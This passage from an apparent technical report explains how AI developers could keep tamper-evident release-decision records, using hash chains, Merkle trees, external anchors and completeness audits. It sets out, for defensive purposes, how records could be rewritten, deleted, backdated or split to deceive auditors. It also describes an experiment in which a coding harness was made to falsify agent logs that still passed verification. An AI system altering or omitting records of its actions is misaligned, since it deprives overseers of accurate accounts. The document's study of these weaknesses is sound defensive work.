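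"Completeness" is narrower here than in a full audit of release decisions. The check would catch a damaged April record, but not the missing record of the 6 July update, because nobody tried to store one. However, the rule also requires firms that use write-once storage to have an audit system that holds people accountable for entering records and for any changes. They must keep its results for as long as the records themselves. eCFR lists backup or another form of redundancy as a further duty, which confirms that regulators distinguish a locked copy from a spare one.

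### Two enforcement cases

In 2016 FINRA, the US securities industry's self-regulator, fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for not keeping electronic records in write-once form. In most cases the failures lasted for prolonged periods. They affected millions of records, and hundreds of millions at some firms. FINRA also found that three of the firms had not kept certain required records at all. The firms neither admitted nor denied the charges.

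According to Fox Business' *FINRA fines Wells Fargo, others $14 million for records' changeable format*, FINRA penalised the firms for leaving records open to alteration, and did not say that anyone had changed a document. This makes enforcement much easier, because a regulator can prove that records were unprotected without proving that someone altered them. The same approach would suit release records, where a skilful alteration might leave no trace. A broker can now comply without write-once storage by keeping a full audit trail.

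The second case began in 2016, when JPMorgan started a project to delete old communications that it no longer had to keep. Its systems failed to remove some of them. While troubleshooting in June 2019, employees ran deletion tasks on messages from early 2018, which the firm had to keep for three years. They believed that the firm's archiving vendor had protected those messages. Dale (2023) reports that the vendor, hired in 2012, had claimed that nobody could permanently delete communications less than 36 months old.

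In one email domain, however, the vendor had not applied the default retention settings, so the deletion tasks permanently removed about 47 million messages from some 8,700 mailboxes. JPMorgan noticed in October 2019, when a team looking for documents for legal cases found a gap, and told the SEC in January 2020. In an order quoted by NBC Chicago, the SEC found that regulators had sought messages that no longer existed in at least 12 investigations. Eight of these were the SEC's own, and JPMorgan told only one of the eight teams about the loss. The SEC concluded that the effect on the investigations was "unknown – and unknowable".

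JPMorgan agreed in June 2023 to pay $4 million. A database at NYU School of Law lists the order under the rule's requirement that firms keep communications, rather than under its write-once clause. Strictly speaking, then, the SEC penalized JPMorgan for losing the emails rather than for the missing lock, although a working lock would have prevented the loss.

JPMorgan had relied on a written assurance, but it could have exposed the fault before running the deletion by placing a trial message in each email domain and trying to delete it. An AI developer can do the same with a dummy decision record in every folder that holds real ones, and can repeat the test whenever the settings change. It can also check the lock on every release record each night, which is harder with tens of millions of emails.

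According to JD Supra, messages that were already under a legal hold survived the deletion. Adding a legal hold to release records that already have a retention date would therefore protect them if someone misconfigured the date, provided that different people controlled the hold and the date.

The same JPMorgan business had agreed in 2021 to pay $125 million for failing to preserve text messages and other communications sent between 2018 and 2020. Write-once storage cannot protect messages that never enter it, so it would not preserve a release approval given in a private chat.

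### Correcting and erasing locked records

Decision records contain personal data. The April record includes the chair's signature and one panel member's dissent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected and, in certain circumstances, to have data erased. A developer that has locked the record until 2035 cannot correct or erase data in the stored file.

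Write-once storage conflicts with the right to erasure only in some cases, because that right depends on particular grounds. One ground is that the data are no longer necessary for their original purpose. A panel member who regrets a vote cannot have it removed on that ground while auditors still need the record. A conflict arises when the record is no longer needed but its storage lock has not expired, or when the record should never have contained the data.

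#### Corrections as new entries

Suppose the approval of 15 June 2028 names the wrong engineer as responsible for a failed safeguard. Correcting the error in a new entry is better for an audit than editing the original, because a reader can see what people believed in June and when they learned otherwise. The GDPR also recognises supplementary statements as a way to complete incomplete data.

The false statement remains in the June file, and someone who opens only that file will not see the correction, because nobody can add a link to a locked file. The developer therefore needs an index, outside the locked files, that displays every correction beside the entry it corrects. Even with this index, a correction cannot help a person whose data should be deleted, such as a user whose medical question someone pasted into a test report.

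#### Personal data outside the log

The developer could instead write "panel member 3" in the locked record and keep the matching name in an ordinary database. To erase the name later, it would delete that database entry. But the executive could also edit the entry to name someone else as the person who approved a release.

A hash of the name in the locked record would expose the swap, but a plain hash would also reveal the name. If the company has 5,000 employees, anyone with a staff list can hash every name in a moment and see which one matches. The developer should hash the name together with a long random number and store that number beside the name in the database. With 128 random bits there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities for each name, too many to try. Once the developer deletes every copy of the name and the number, the hash in the log no longer helps anyone find the person.

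Other details may still identify someone. "The chair of the release panel on 20 April 2028" describes only one person, and former colleagues will know who cast the single dissenting vote. Removing those details would make it harder to answer two of Brandes's questions, on who decided and why the matter was unsettled. This method therefore works poorly for the names of the people who made the decision, although it works well for names an auditor doesn't need.

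#### Destroying the key

A third method is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key before locking the record. To erase the data, the developer destroys the key. The locked file does not change, so its hash still matches, but nobody can read the encrypted data. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder does this and issues a receipt for each erasure.

His report describes several gaps in the method. The recorder can erase personal data this way only if it was told to encrypt them when it captured the run. The method does not cover binary files, oversized files, media, or runs captured from inside the agent's own program. An earlier set of erasure commands reported success without doing anything. The report concerns logs of AI agents, but the method would also work for release records. The most important gap there would be the lack of coverage for some files and media. A scanned memo or a recording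 of the panel meeting could contain the same names as the encrypted fields, and those names would remain readable after the key was destroyed.

The developer must also destroy every copy of the key, including those in backups, and the encryption must stay secure for as long as the encrypted file exists. The GDPR does not specify whether destroying a key counts as erasure, so a developer that relies on this takes a legal risk. Anyone who can destroy keys can also make audit evidence unreadable. If the developer encrypts only names and leaves the reasons, test counts and result in plain text, nobody can use an erasure request to hide the April refusal.

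#### Exceptions to erasure

The GDPR allows an organisation to refuse erasure to the extent that it needs the data to comply with a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The first exception covers only obligations under EU or member state law, so a US retention rule would not qualify by itself, and neither would a developer's own policy of keeping release records for ten years. A developer that keeps these records voluntarily would need other grounds for holding each person's data.

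The exception for legal claims can cover records under a legal hold, but software may apply it too broadly. In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's recorder, one active hold blocks every erasure until it is released. In a release log that worked this way, a hold for a lawsuit over the July rollback would also prevent erasure of an employee's name that appears only in the March approval. The GDPR's exception applies only as far as the data is needed for the claim, so a hold should cover only the records that the dispute concerns. The developer should also choose its lock dates with these limits in mind, because in compliance mode it can extend a lock but not shorten it.

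## Hash chains, Merkle trees and external anchors

An auditor who examines the fictional developer's records in 2031 has to trust whoever set up and ran the storage lock. Hash chains and anchors remove most of the need for that trust. If the developer stored one short value outside the company in 2028, the auditor can use it to tell whether anyone has since changed, removed or inserted a record.

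### Chaining the six records

A hash depends on exact bytes, so two versions of a record can mean the same thing but have unrelated hashes. This happens if one program writes the date of the April refusal as "20 April 2028" and another writes "2028-04-20". Reordering the fields or switching between the two ways computers can encode the letter é also changes the hash. The developer must therefore put every record into one fixed form before hashing it.

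*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a proposal for logging what AI agents do, gives the example of the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published set of rules for writing structured text identically every time. Screenshots, transcripts and attachments need equivalent rules, which must also cover redacted documents. The developer should keep its rules with the records, because an auditor who finds a hash mismatch years later has to rule out formatting as the cause.

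Call the fixed form of record i rᵢ. The developer then computes

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where ‖ means that one string of bytes follows the other. SHA-256 is a standard hash function that turns an input of any length into 32 bytes. The first record has no predecessor, so 32 zero bytes serve as h₀.

| Record | Decision in 2028 | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 2 March: staff use approved | h₁ = SHA-256(h₀ ‖ r₁) |
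| r₂ | 20 April: public release refused | h₂ = SHA-256(h₁ ‖ r₂) |
| r₃ | 11 May: one test waived | h₃ = SHA-256(h₂ ‖ r₃) |
| r₄ | 12 May: preview approved | h₄ = SHA-256(h₃ ‖ r₄) |
| r₅ | 15 June: general release approved | h₅ = SHA-256(h₄ ‖ r₅) |
| r₆ | 9 July: update rolled back | h₆ = SHA-256(h₅ ‖ r₆) |

If an executive changes "refused" to "approved" in record 2, the record produces a different h₂. Since h₂ goes into h₃, h₃ changes too, although nobody touched the waiver, and so does every later hash through h₆. An auditor who recomputes the chain from the beginning gets five hashes that differ from the stored ones.

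The executive can avoid this by recomputing h₂ to h₆ and storing the new values, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The altered chain then passes every check. Deleting records 5 and 6 is easier still, because records 1 to 4 and their hashes already form a valid chain. The log would end with the preview and would no longer show who approved the general release or that the developer later rolled back an update.

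Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured how much tampering a hash chain detects by itself. They generated a log of 10,000 actions by an AI agent and tampered with it at ten positions, including the last two. The chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed both kinds of tampering at the final entry, because no later entry holds that entry's hash. Negi and Beshane (2026), in *PerceptFence*, acknowledge a similar gap in the audit log of their privacy filter for screen-sharing assistants. Its chain detects changes to the entries still present but not the loss of entries from the end of the log.

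The tests used synthetic actions, but the result also applies to release decisions because it follows from how a hash chain works, regardless of what the entries contain. The gap is worse in a short log, where the final entry may be one of six and often records a decision still in dispute. The tests also understate what a log's owner could do. If the owner had recomputed the later hashes after each edit, the chain would not have detected a change to any entry.

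### What an anchor exposes

At 18:00 on 9 July 2028, after recording the rollback, the developer sends an outside party the length of its log, 6, and the hash h₆. The outside party notes the time and keeps both values. The table shows what an auditor would find after various later changes.

| Later change to the log | Chain checked by itself | Chain checked against the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Edit record 2, leave the stored hashes | Fails | Fails |
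| Edit record 2, recompute h₂ to h₆ | Passes | Fails: h₆ differs |
| Delete records 5 and 6 | Passes | Fails: four records, not six |
| Insert a backdated approval after record 2, recompute | Passes | Fails: the sixth hash differs |
| Swap the waiver and the preview approval, recompute | Passes | Fails: h₆ differs |
| Add the withdrawal in 2030 as record 7 | Passes | Passes: the first six records still give h₆ |

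The hash alone would reveal a problem with a four-record log, but not whether someone had removed or altered records. With the length, the auditor knows that at least two records are missing and can ask for them.

If this was the developer's first anchor, someone could have rewritten the April refusal at any time before 9 July, and the anchor would protect the rewritten version. As Brömme explains, an anchor shows that the records existed no later than the anchor time. It doesn't show that anyone wrote them on the dates they carry, and it can't reveal a decision that nobody recorded, such as the update of 6 July. A developer can show that a record is no older than it claims by copying the latest anchor's receipt into it, since nobody could have had that receipt before the anchor was made.

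Whoever controls the software that submits anchors could suppress a real record and anchor a harmless substitute. Brömme's remedies include having people and systems sign records before they are hashed, and letting only authorised components submit anchors. In a release log, the chair and any dissenting member could sign the record and keep their own copies, which would contradict a substitute.

### Merkle trees and their proofs

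To check record 2 against h₆, an auditor needs the full text of records 3 to 6, because each of those texts went into a later hash. That is awkward if a court wants the April refusal and the June approval contains trade secrets. A *Merkle tree* solves this by hashing each record separately and then combining the hashes in pairs until only one, the *root*, remains. If L₁ to L₆ are the hashes of the six records, the tree is:

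| Combined hash | Records it covers |
|---|---|
| A = SHA-256(L₁ ‖ L₂) | 1 and 2 |
| B = SHA-256(L₃ ‖ L₄) | 3 and 4 |
| C = SHA-256(L₅ ‖ L₆) | 5 and 6 |
| D = SHA-256(A ‖ B) | 1 to 4 |
| Root = SHA-256(D ‖ C) | 1 to 6 |

An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular record is in the log. For the refusal, the developer gives the auditor record 2 and the hashes L₁, B and C. The auditor hashes the record to get L₂, then hashes L₁ and L₂ together to get A, A and B to get D, and D and C to get the root. If the result equals the anchored root, record 2 was in the log when the developer anchored that root, and the auditor has seen no other record. Each additional hash doubles the number of records that the proof can cover. A proof for a log of 1,024 (2¹⁰) records needs 10 hashes, or 320 bytes, and a proof for a log of a million needs 20.

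A *consistency proof* shows that a later log extends an earlier one without changing it. After the preview approval of 12 May, the log had four records and its root was D. In July, an auditor who kept D needs only C to confirm that the new root is SHA-256(D ‖ C), which shows that the first four records are unchanged and in the same order. For some log lengths the proof needs more hashes, but in a log of 1,024 records it never needs more than 11.

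These two proofs can show that nobody removed a record that was once in the log, but not that every decision entered it. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, therefore claims too much when it presents them as a way to establish that a log omits nothing.

Anchoring matters as much for a Merkle tree as for a hash chain, because someone who controls the whole log can rebuild the tree and replace its root. When Bindschaedler and colleagues added Merkle trees to their chain, they detected tampering at all ten positions, including the last, because the tampering did not change the stored roots.

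Including the log's length in the anchor also distinguishes logs that have the same root. Bindschaedler and colleagues fill gaps at the bottom of a tree by repeating the last hash. With this method, the three-record log of 11 May would have the same root as a four-record log that listed the waiver twice.

A developer with a few hundred release decisions could manage without a Merkle tree. If it chained the hashes of its records instead of their texts, proving that one record belongs to a log of 1,024 would take at most 1,023 hashes, or about 33 kilobytes. Merkle trees become valuable for services that hold millions of entries from many customers, including some where a developer might store its anchors.

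Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt the details of each action with a separate key to limit what an auditor can read. An auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand receives three keys and can check that the decrypted details match the anchored hashes. However, their software derives all the keys in a batch from one batch key, so anyone who obtains that key, for example through a subpoena, can read the whole batch. A release log is small enough to use an unrelated random key for each record instead.

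### Different histories for different readers

The developer could keep two logs from 20 April onwards, showing the regulator one in which the panel refused the release and an investor one in which the panel approved it. Both logs would have valid chains, roots, inclusion proofs and consistency proofs, so neither reader could detect the deception alone. They would have to compare their anchors and find different hashes for logs of the same length. If the developer had signed both hashes, it would struggle to blame an outsider for the second log.

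In the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, neither chains nor Merkle trees exposed any of ten such splits, while checking against anchors exposed all ten. But the researchers compared the false version with anchors made for the true one. A developer that planned to deceive from the outset could anchor both versions. Under their design, the earlier anchor for a given batch counts, and a conflicting one from the same account is evidence of misconduct. A developer could evade this rule by using a second account, so readers must know which account is official. For release decisions, a regulator could require each developer to declare a single place and account for its anchors, and could ignore any others.

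### Where to lodge an anchor

A *timestamp authority* receives a hash, adds the time and signs the two together. Under RFC 3161, the internet standard for this service, the authority checks only that the hash has the right length, and it never sees the records. Because the authority accepts only a hash, the developer has to write a short statement containing the number 6 and h₆, hash the statement and send the resulting hash. The developer must keep both the statement and the signed reply.

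Timestamp authorities offer little protection against split histories because they will stamp anything. On 20 April the developer could have obtained genuine stamps for both a refusal and an approval, kept both, and decided years later which to produce. This trick fails if the developer must send every stamp to a regulator on the day it receives it.

A *transparency log* is a public Merkle tree to which many parties submit entries. Browsers rely on such logs to make it harder to issue a false website certificate unnoticed. Those logs accept only certificates, so a release log would need a general-purpose one, such as the log that the Sigstore project runs for signed software. Anyone watching a public log for entries under the developer's key would notice conflicting anchors. The log's operator could still rebuild the whole tree with altered contents, so Kamimura suggests also lodging the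 tree's root with a third party periodically. A developer can't solve the problem by running its own transparency log because, as Brömme points out, a log inside the same organisation may reveal tampering but still requires trust in that organisation.

A *blockchain* is a ledger copied across many independent computers. Bindschaedler and colleagues used 100 test transactions to estimate the cost of anchoring. At their assumed prices, an anchor costs about $6.89 on Ethereum itself and less than a quarter of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. A daily anchor for ten years would cost about $25,000 on Ethereum or about $8 on the cheaper network. Fees vary widely, but neither total would deter a frontier developer.

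The developer could also send the length and hash directly to its regulator or an outside auditor. The recipient only has to store them safely and can ask questions if an expected anchor doesn't arrive.

| Place | What a later reader must trust | What others learn | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | The authority's clock and its care of its signing key | The authority sees a hash and when it arrived | A thief with the key backdates stamps; the developer loses or withholds a reply |
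| Transparency log | The operator, unless outsiders monitor the log | The public sees the hash, the time and usually the sender's key | The operator shows readers different versions or closes the log |
| Blockchain | That the network survives and does not reverse old entries | Everyone sees the hash, the time and the account, permanently | Congestion delays an anchor; the developer loses control of its account |
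| Regulator or auditor | That the recipient keeps the values unaltered | Only the recipient sees them | The recipient loses them or colludes; other readers cannot check independently |

Bindschaedler and colleagues favour blockchains because two parties in a dispute can use one without having agreed beforehand whom to trust. This helps when one company's AI agent causes harm at another company. It matters less for release decisions, because a regulator can name an acceptable anchor before any dispute arises. The researchers did not test their design against the alternatives, and they concede that a timestamp authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor.

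Anchoring the log with both a regulator and one public place would cover the main weaknesses of each. The regulator would notice a missing anchor, and the public copy would show if the regulator's file had changed. Neither would hold the records themselves, so if the developer lost them, the anchors would prove only that a log of a certain length had existed.

### The interval between anchors

The developer can rewrite its newest records undetected until it makes the next anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues call this interval the compromise window. They assume that an agent takes one action a second, so an anchor after every 100 actions leaves a window of 100 seconds. At the pace of the fictional log, 100 release decisions would take about seven years, so the developer should anchor at fixed time intervals rather than after a set number of decisions.

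If records are anchored daily at 18:00, the refusal recorded at 16:25 on 20 April can be changed for 95 minutes. If they are anchored only at month-end, it can be changed for ten days, and the waiver of 11 May can be changed until 31 May, more than two weeks after the preview began.

The developer should also anchor the log on days without a decision. An anchor at 18:00 on 8 July 2028 would give a length of 5, since the rollback came a day later. If in 2030 the developer inserted an approval dated 6 July to cover up the missing one for that day's update, the log up to 8 July would contain six records instead of five. The 9 July anchor, with its length of 6, would also expose that insertion. But the 8 July anchor would be needed to expose an insertion made on the afternoon of 9 July, before the developer lodged that day's anchor.

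An anchor may be late because a blockchain is congested or a timestamp authority is offline. But a developer can also hold back an anchor while it decides what the record should say, and the two kinds of delay look the same from outside. Bindschaedler and colleagues list strategic delay as a limitation of their system that only an outside monitor who expects regular anchors can reduce. If the waiver dated 11 May first appears in an anchor on 2 June, an auditor should treat 2 June as the latest date it could have been written. The waiver might be genuine, or someone might have written it after the preview started, to justify skipping the test. Anchoring the record in two places reduces the number of innocent delays, which makes any remaining delay more suspicious.

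### Guessing what a hash conceals

Someone could work out a short record from its published hash by guessing, just as they could with a plain hash of an employee's name. Suppose the developer publishes h₁ and h₂, and a competitor wants to know what the panel decided on 20 April. If record 2 contained only a date, a model name and a result, the competitor could append each plausible text to h₁, hash the combination and see which one gives h₂. The full April record is much harder to guess because it includes details such as the hash of the stored test answers, but a two-line waiver might not include such details.

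An inclusion proof can leak information in the same way. To prove that record 2 is in the tree, the developer must reveal L₁, and the recipient can then test guesses about record 1.

*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes training-data logs that replace people's identifiers with plain SHA-256 hashes. Only the root of the tree goes onto a blockchain, so the public can't test guesses against an individual entry. But someone who can read the logs and has a list of the identifiers can still match them to the hashes. A release log that hashed the names of vetted preview customers would have the same weakness.

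The remedy is the same as for employees' names. The developer adds a long random number to each record before hashing it, and discloses that number only with the record.

Even an unguessable hash reveals when someone submitted it. If the developer published an anchor only after each decision, journalists could watch for one and infer that a release was near. Publishing an anchor every day hides the timing of decisions, provided that the anchor also changes on days without a decision. The developer can ensure this by adding a new random number to each day's statement of length and hash, and publishing only the statement's hash.

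### Keeping the evidence valid for ten years

A record the developer must keep until 2038 may outlast the cryptography that protects it. Weak signatures and weak hashes affect an anchored log differently.

If a signature algorithm fails, an attacker can work out the secret key from the public one and sign anything. In 2034 the executive could produce an April record that says "approved", with what appears to be the chair's valid signature. The hash anchored in 2028 would still expose the forgery, because the forged text has a different hash. But if the timestamp authority's signature relied on the same weak algorithm, an attacker could forge the anchor too, by making a timestamp for the forged record and dating it 2028.

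Values that a regulator has kept in its own files since 2028 do not have this problem, because their credibility comes from who kept them. The same is true of old blockchain entries, as long as independent parties still hold copies. Bitcoin and Ethereum accounts rely on signatures, so someone who could forge the developer's signature could submit new anchors in its name, but could not change the old entries in other people's copies.

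Hash functions can become vulnerable to collisions before they become vulnerable to harder attacks. In a *collision*, an attacker finds two texts with the same hash and is free to choose both. This is much easier than finding a second text with the same hash as one that someone else chose. In 2017, researchers at CWI Amsterdam and Google produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function, but nobody has publicly shown how to find a second file for an existing SHA-1 hash.

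Collisions are still a serious problem for release records because the developer writes the texts. A developer that could find collisions could prepare a refusal and an approval with the same hash, anchor that hash once, and later produce whichever suited it. Records from before collisions became feasible would remain reliable for as long as nobody could create a different text with an existing record's hash. No one is known to have found a collision in SHA-256. Brömme uses SHA-512, which has a longer output, as a precaution for long-lived records, but notes that the US standards agency NIST still approves both.

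#### Renewing timestamps

A developer can keep a timestamp valid for longer by having it stamped again before its algorithm becomes insecure. The Evidence Record Syntax, an internet standard published in 2007 as RFC 4998, describes how to do this. If only the signature is weakening, a new stamp over the old one is enough, because it shows that the old stamp existed before anyone could have forged it. If the hash function is weakening, the developer must also hash the original records again with a stronger function, because someone may be able to produce a different text with the same old hash.

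Suppose a developer obtained a stamp in 2025, renewed it in January 2027 with a stronger signature, and the old signature algorithm failed publicly in 2029. An auditor in 2034 would verify the 2027 stamp and conclude that the 2025 stamp existed at least two years before forgery became possible. If the developer had waited until 2030 to renew, the new stamp would prove only that the old one existed in 2030, by which time anyone could have forged it. Auditors must also reject stamps that use the old algorithm and were not renewed before it failed, because a forger could still produce one.

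#### The December 2026 disclosure

On 2 December 2026, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses are mathematical and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

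Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the algorithms or specify whether the weaknesses affect signatures, hashes or encryption. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not provide these details either, and that its technology chief declined to identify the algorithms but called the discovery new and valid.

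The best clues are in the NSA's guidance, which lists algorithms for operators to look for. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from this list that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many systems use for signatures, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The list omits RSA, an older method, and the larger curve P-384. He regards both as stopgaps until systems can adopt ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum signature standards. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, reads the guidance similarly in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), but stresses that the actual risk is unknown.

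If Valsorda is right, the immediate concern is the signatures on timestamps, transparency log roots and the release records themselves. The passage he analyses concerns key exchange, signatures and certificates, not hash functions, so it gives no reason to abandon SHA-256 chains or Merkle trees. A developer with timestamps based on 256-bit curves should renew them now instead of waiting for confirmation, because renewal takes little effort and cannot restore trust in a timestamp once someone could have forged it.

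The choice of the new signature also needs care. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack, found with Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens the post-quantum signature scheme HAWK. No production system was affected, but a developer that had chosen HAWK for a ten-year archive would have had to start replacing it. Unlike HAWK, ML-DSA is a NIST standard. For extra protection, the developer could obtain another stamp that uses SLH-DSA, a NIST standard whose security depends only on hash functions. The log already relies on hash functions, so this stamp would add few new security assumptions.

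## What it means for the records to be complete

Write-once storage and anchors would not have exposed the fictional developer's unrecorded update of 6 July 2028, because there was no record to lock or hash. To look for such gaps, an auditor must first decide what "complete" means, because people use the word for at least five properties of a set of records.

### Five meanings of "complete"

| Meaning | How to check it | Result for the fictional log |
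|---|---|---|
| Every field has an entry | A program inspects each record | Passes |
| The numbering has no gaps | A program counts the records | Passes: they run from 1 to 6 |
| Every decision has a record | Compare the log with a list that someone else keeps | Fails: the update of 6 July has none |
| Each record includes all the evidence, with failed and repeated tests | Compare it with the test platform's own log | The April record passes: it lists all three runs |
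| The developer wrote each record on time | Compare anchor times with the times when access changed | Depends on how often the developer anchors |

An auditor investigating a harmful release needs, above all, a record of every decision. If a record is missing, so are the reasons, the evidence and the date. The auditor also needs all the evidence behind each decision, because a few selected test results can make a reckless approval look careful. Late records are less useful because people may have invented the reasons after the decision. An auditor can easily check that every field is filled and the numbering is unbroken, and a failed check reveals a problem, but a log can pass both checks with half of the developer's decisions missing.

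Numbering is weak evidence that the records are complete, because the developer assigns a number only when it writes a record, so an unrecorded decision leaves no gap. The rollback of 9 July, for example, was the seventh decision of the year but is record 6. Removing the newest records also leaves no gap. *CATP* (2026), a paper on audit evidence for AI agents, describes a log of 600 entries that still passed its own check after the last 50, or the last 250, were removed.

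Numbers are more useful if someone else issues them before the outcome is known. If the board's secretary numbered every release proposal on arrival, a proposal without a recorded outcome would leave a visible gap. This still wouldn't reveal the July update, because nobody proposed it.

Designers of audit logs disagree about whether a log can show that its records are complete. *Mandato* (2026), which proposes a chained log of AI agents' permissions, states that an auditor with the log and its checkpoints can verify completeness without trusting the operator. This is true only if completeness means that nobody has removed an entry already covered by a checkpoint. Abak's *AIREP* (2026) is more cautious. In its format for evidence about AI decisions, records carry sequence numbers, and at the highest assurance level an independent witness signs the length of the chain, but Abak says that even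 this does not establish that the history is complete. From here on, "completeness" means that every decision that should have a record has one.

A date field is also not enough to establish timeliness. Bradley B (2026) warns in *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* that matching records from two parties show that they agree on what happened, but not which event came first. If the preview opened at 14:00 on 12 May and its approval first appears in that day's 18:00 anchor, the order remains unknown. To prove that approval came first, the developer would have to anchor it before opening access, and the auditor would need a reliable record of when access opened.

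### Occurrence and completeness in auditing

Financial auditors have long distinguished false entries from missing ones. *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)*, an international auditing standard, uses *occurrence* to mean that recorded events happened and concern the company, which is untrue when a company invents sales. *Completeness* means that "all transactions and events that should have been recorded have been recorded", which is untrue when a company hides debts.

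Auditors test occurrence and completeness by searching in opposite directions. To test occurrence, an auditor picks a record, such as the approval of 15 June, and looks for evidence that the public gained access that day. To test completeness, the auditor starts outside the log, with a change in what users received, and looks for the matching record. An auditor who starts from the log will never find the July update.

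Software for reading logs mostly helps auditors check and search the records that exist. In the prototype by Ojewale and colleagues, a program recomputes the hash chain and reports how many events it checked and where the first mismatch is. An auditor can then filter the log for all approvals for a particular production system. The resulting list includes only approvals that someone recorded, and it would look just as orderly if several were missing.

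The standard's definition of completeness also requires companies to include all related disclosures, much as a decision record should include all the evidence. The standard's nearest equivalent to timeliness is *cutoff*, which requires companies to record events in the correct accounting period. Cutoff is far too loose for release decisions, because a waiver written three weeks after a launch would usually fall in the same financial year.

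An auditor also cannot rely only on asking the release panel whether it records everything, because under the standard, inquiry alone is not enough to establish that a control is well designed and in use. Evidence that people followed a manual procedure once does not show that they followed it at other times. For example, watching the panel's secretary file a record in 2031 gives an auditor little evidence of whether the panel filed its records in July 2028.

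### Why a developer's own records cannot prove completeness

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* contains a short proof that no amount of cryptography applied to a party's own entries can show that it omitted nothing. The proof has three premises:

- The audited party writes its own records and may sign them. It may omit an action, but it never records one that it did not take.
- Independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records.
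- The auditor applies a rule that reads only the records and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

The claim that the fictional developer recorded every refusal in 2028 is true in the first of these two possible histories and false in the second. In history A, the panel refused one release, on 20 April, and recorded it. In history B, the panel also refused a second proposal on 1 June, and nobody recorded that refusal. The log holds the same six records in both histories, with the same signatures and final hash h₆, and the regulator holds the same anchor.

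The auditor's rule depends only on the available records, so if these are identical in histories A and B, the rule must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in history B and "contradicted" would be wrong in history A, so a sound rule can return only "undecidable".

The paper generalises this. If an unrecorded violation could be added to any possible history without changing the independent records that the auditor reads, no sound rule can return "supported". An anchor held by an outsider does not help, because the developer computed the anchor from the entries it chose to write. The paper is about the actions of AI agents, but the argument also applies to release decisions because it depends only on which histories leave the same records.

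The result depends on the premise that an omission leaves the independent records unchanged. If product teams had to lodge every proposal with the regulator before the panel met, history B would contain an extra proposal with no recorded outcome, and the auditor could tell the histories apart. The result would hold without the premise that the audited party never invents an action. That premise favours the developer, and dropping it would allow more histories while keeping the two above.

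Another way to keep the records complete is to block an action until its record exists, as *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) does for permissions given to AI agents. This works better for approvals than for refusals, because a panel can turn down a release in conversation without using the system.

Soundness is also a stricter standard than that of ordinary auditing, which aims for what *ISA 315* calls an "acceptably low level of audit risk". An auditor might reasonably believe that the developer recorded every refusal if a dozen people attended each meeting, several have since left the company, and none has mentioned an unrecorded refusal. But that belief would rest on the witnesses and their incentives, and the hash chain would not support it.

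Disproving completeness is much easier than proving it. A single trustworthy entry showing that the public received a new version on 6 July, with no matching decision record, contradicts the claim that the log is complete.

### An experiment with 28 false records

The paper cites an experiment in *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) that produced the same result in working software. An AI agent runs inside a *harness*, a program that passes messages between the model and its tools and also records the run. The researchers added a hash chain to the record of a coding harness called aider, then made aider falsify the record as it wrote it. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain's verification.

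The researchers also kept a separate ledger in a process that the harness could not control. It captured every message to and from the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. They then compared the record with the ledger to find omissions, which appeared only in the ledger, and fabrications or alterations, which appeared only in the record. This comparison exposed all 28 false records.

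That was the easiest test, because the researchers knew what was false. In a harder one, they fixed the comparison rules before collecting 84 new records, then altered copies of 66 of them. The comparison found 64 of the alterations, including 29 of 30 omissions. The check for fabricated or altered text flagged none of the 84 originals. On an earlier set of 115 originals, it had flagged 37 under the exemptions named in advance, and one after the researchers added more exemptions.

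Reading a record carefully did not replace checking it against a second account. Dai and colleagues asked two AI models whether records were faithful. The first model called seven of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, along with five of 13 honest records. The second called eight of the 14 unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest records. Neither model could tell records with omissions from honest ones.

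Some omissions were accidental. In 19 of 28 runs, another harness, SWE-agent, failed to record actions the model had requested, although nobody had tampered with it. For example, when the model asked for several actions at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single action, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The saved records looked orderly, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because of the ledger.

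The hash chain's failure also applies to release decisions, since a chain of decision records covers only what someone writes in it. The ledger's success rate does not carry over, because it depends on the harness having to contact the model and act on a computer. A ledger at those two points can capture nearly everything the harness does. Public access to a model must likewise pass through the developer's servers, but a refusal to release the model need not pass through any system.

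### Measuring coverage

An auditor can measure how much of an independent population the decision records cover:

coverage = decisions in the population that have a matching record ÷ all decisions in the population

One such population is the *serving log*, in which the developer's servers record which version they offered to which users. The infrastructure team keeps the log, and the release panel cannot edit it. For 2028 it shows five changes.

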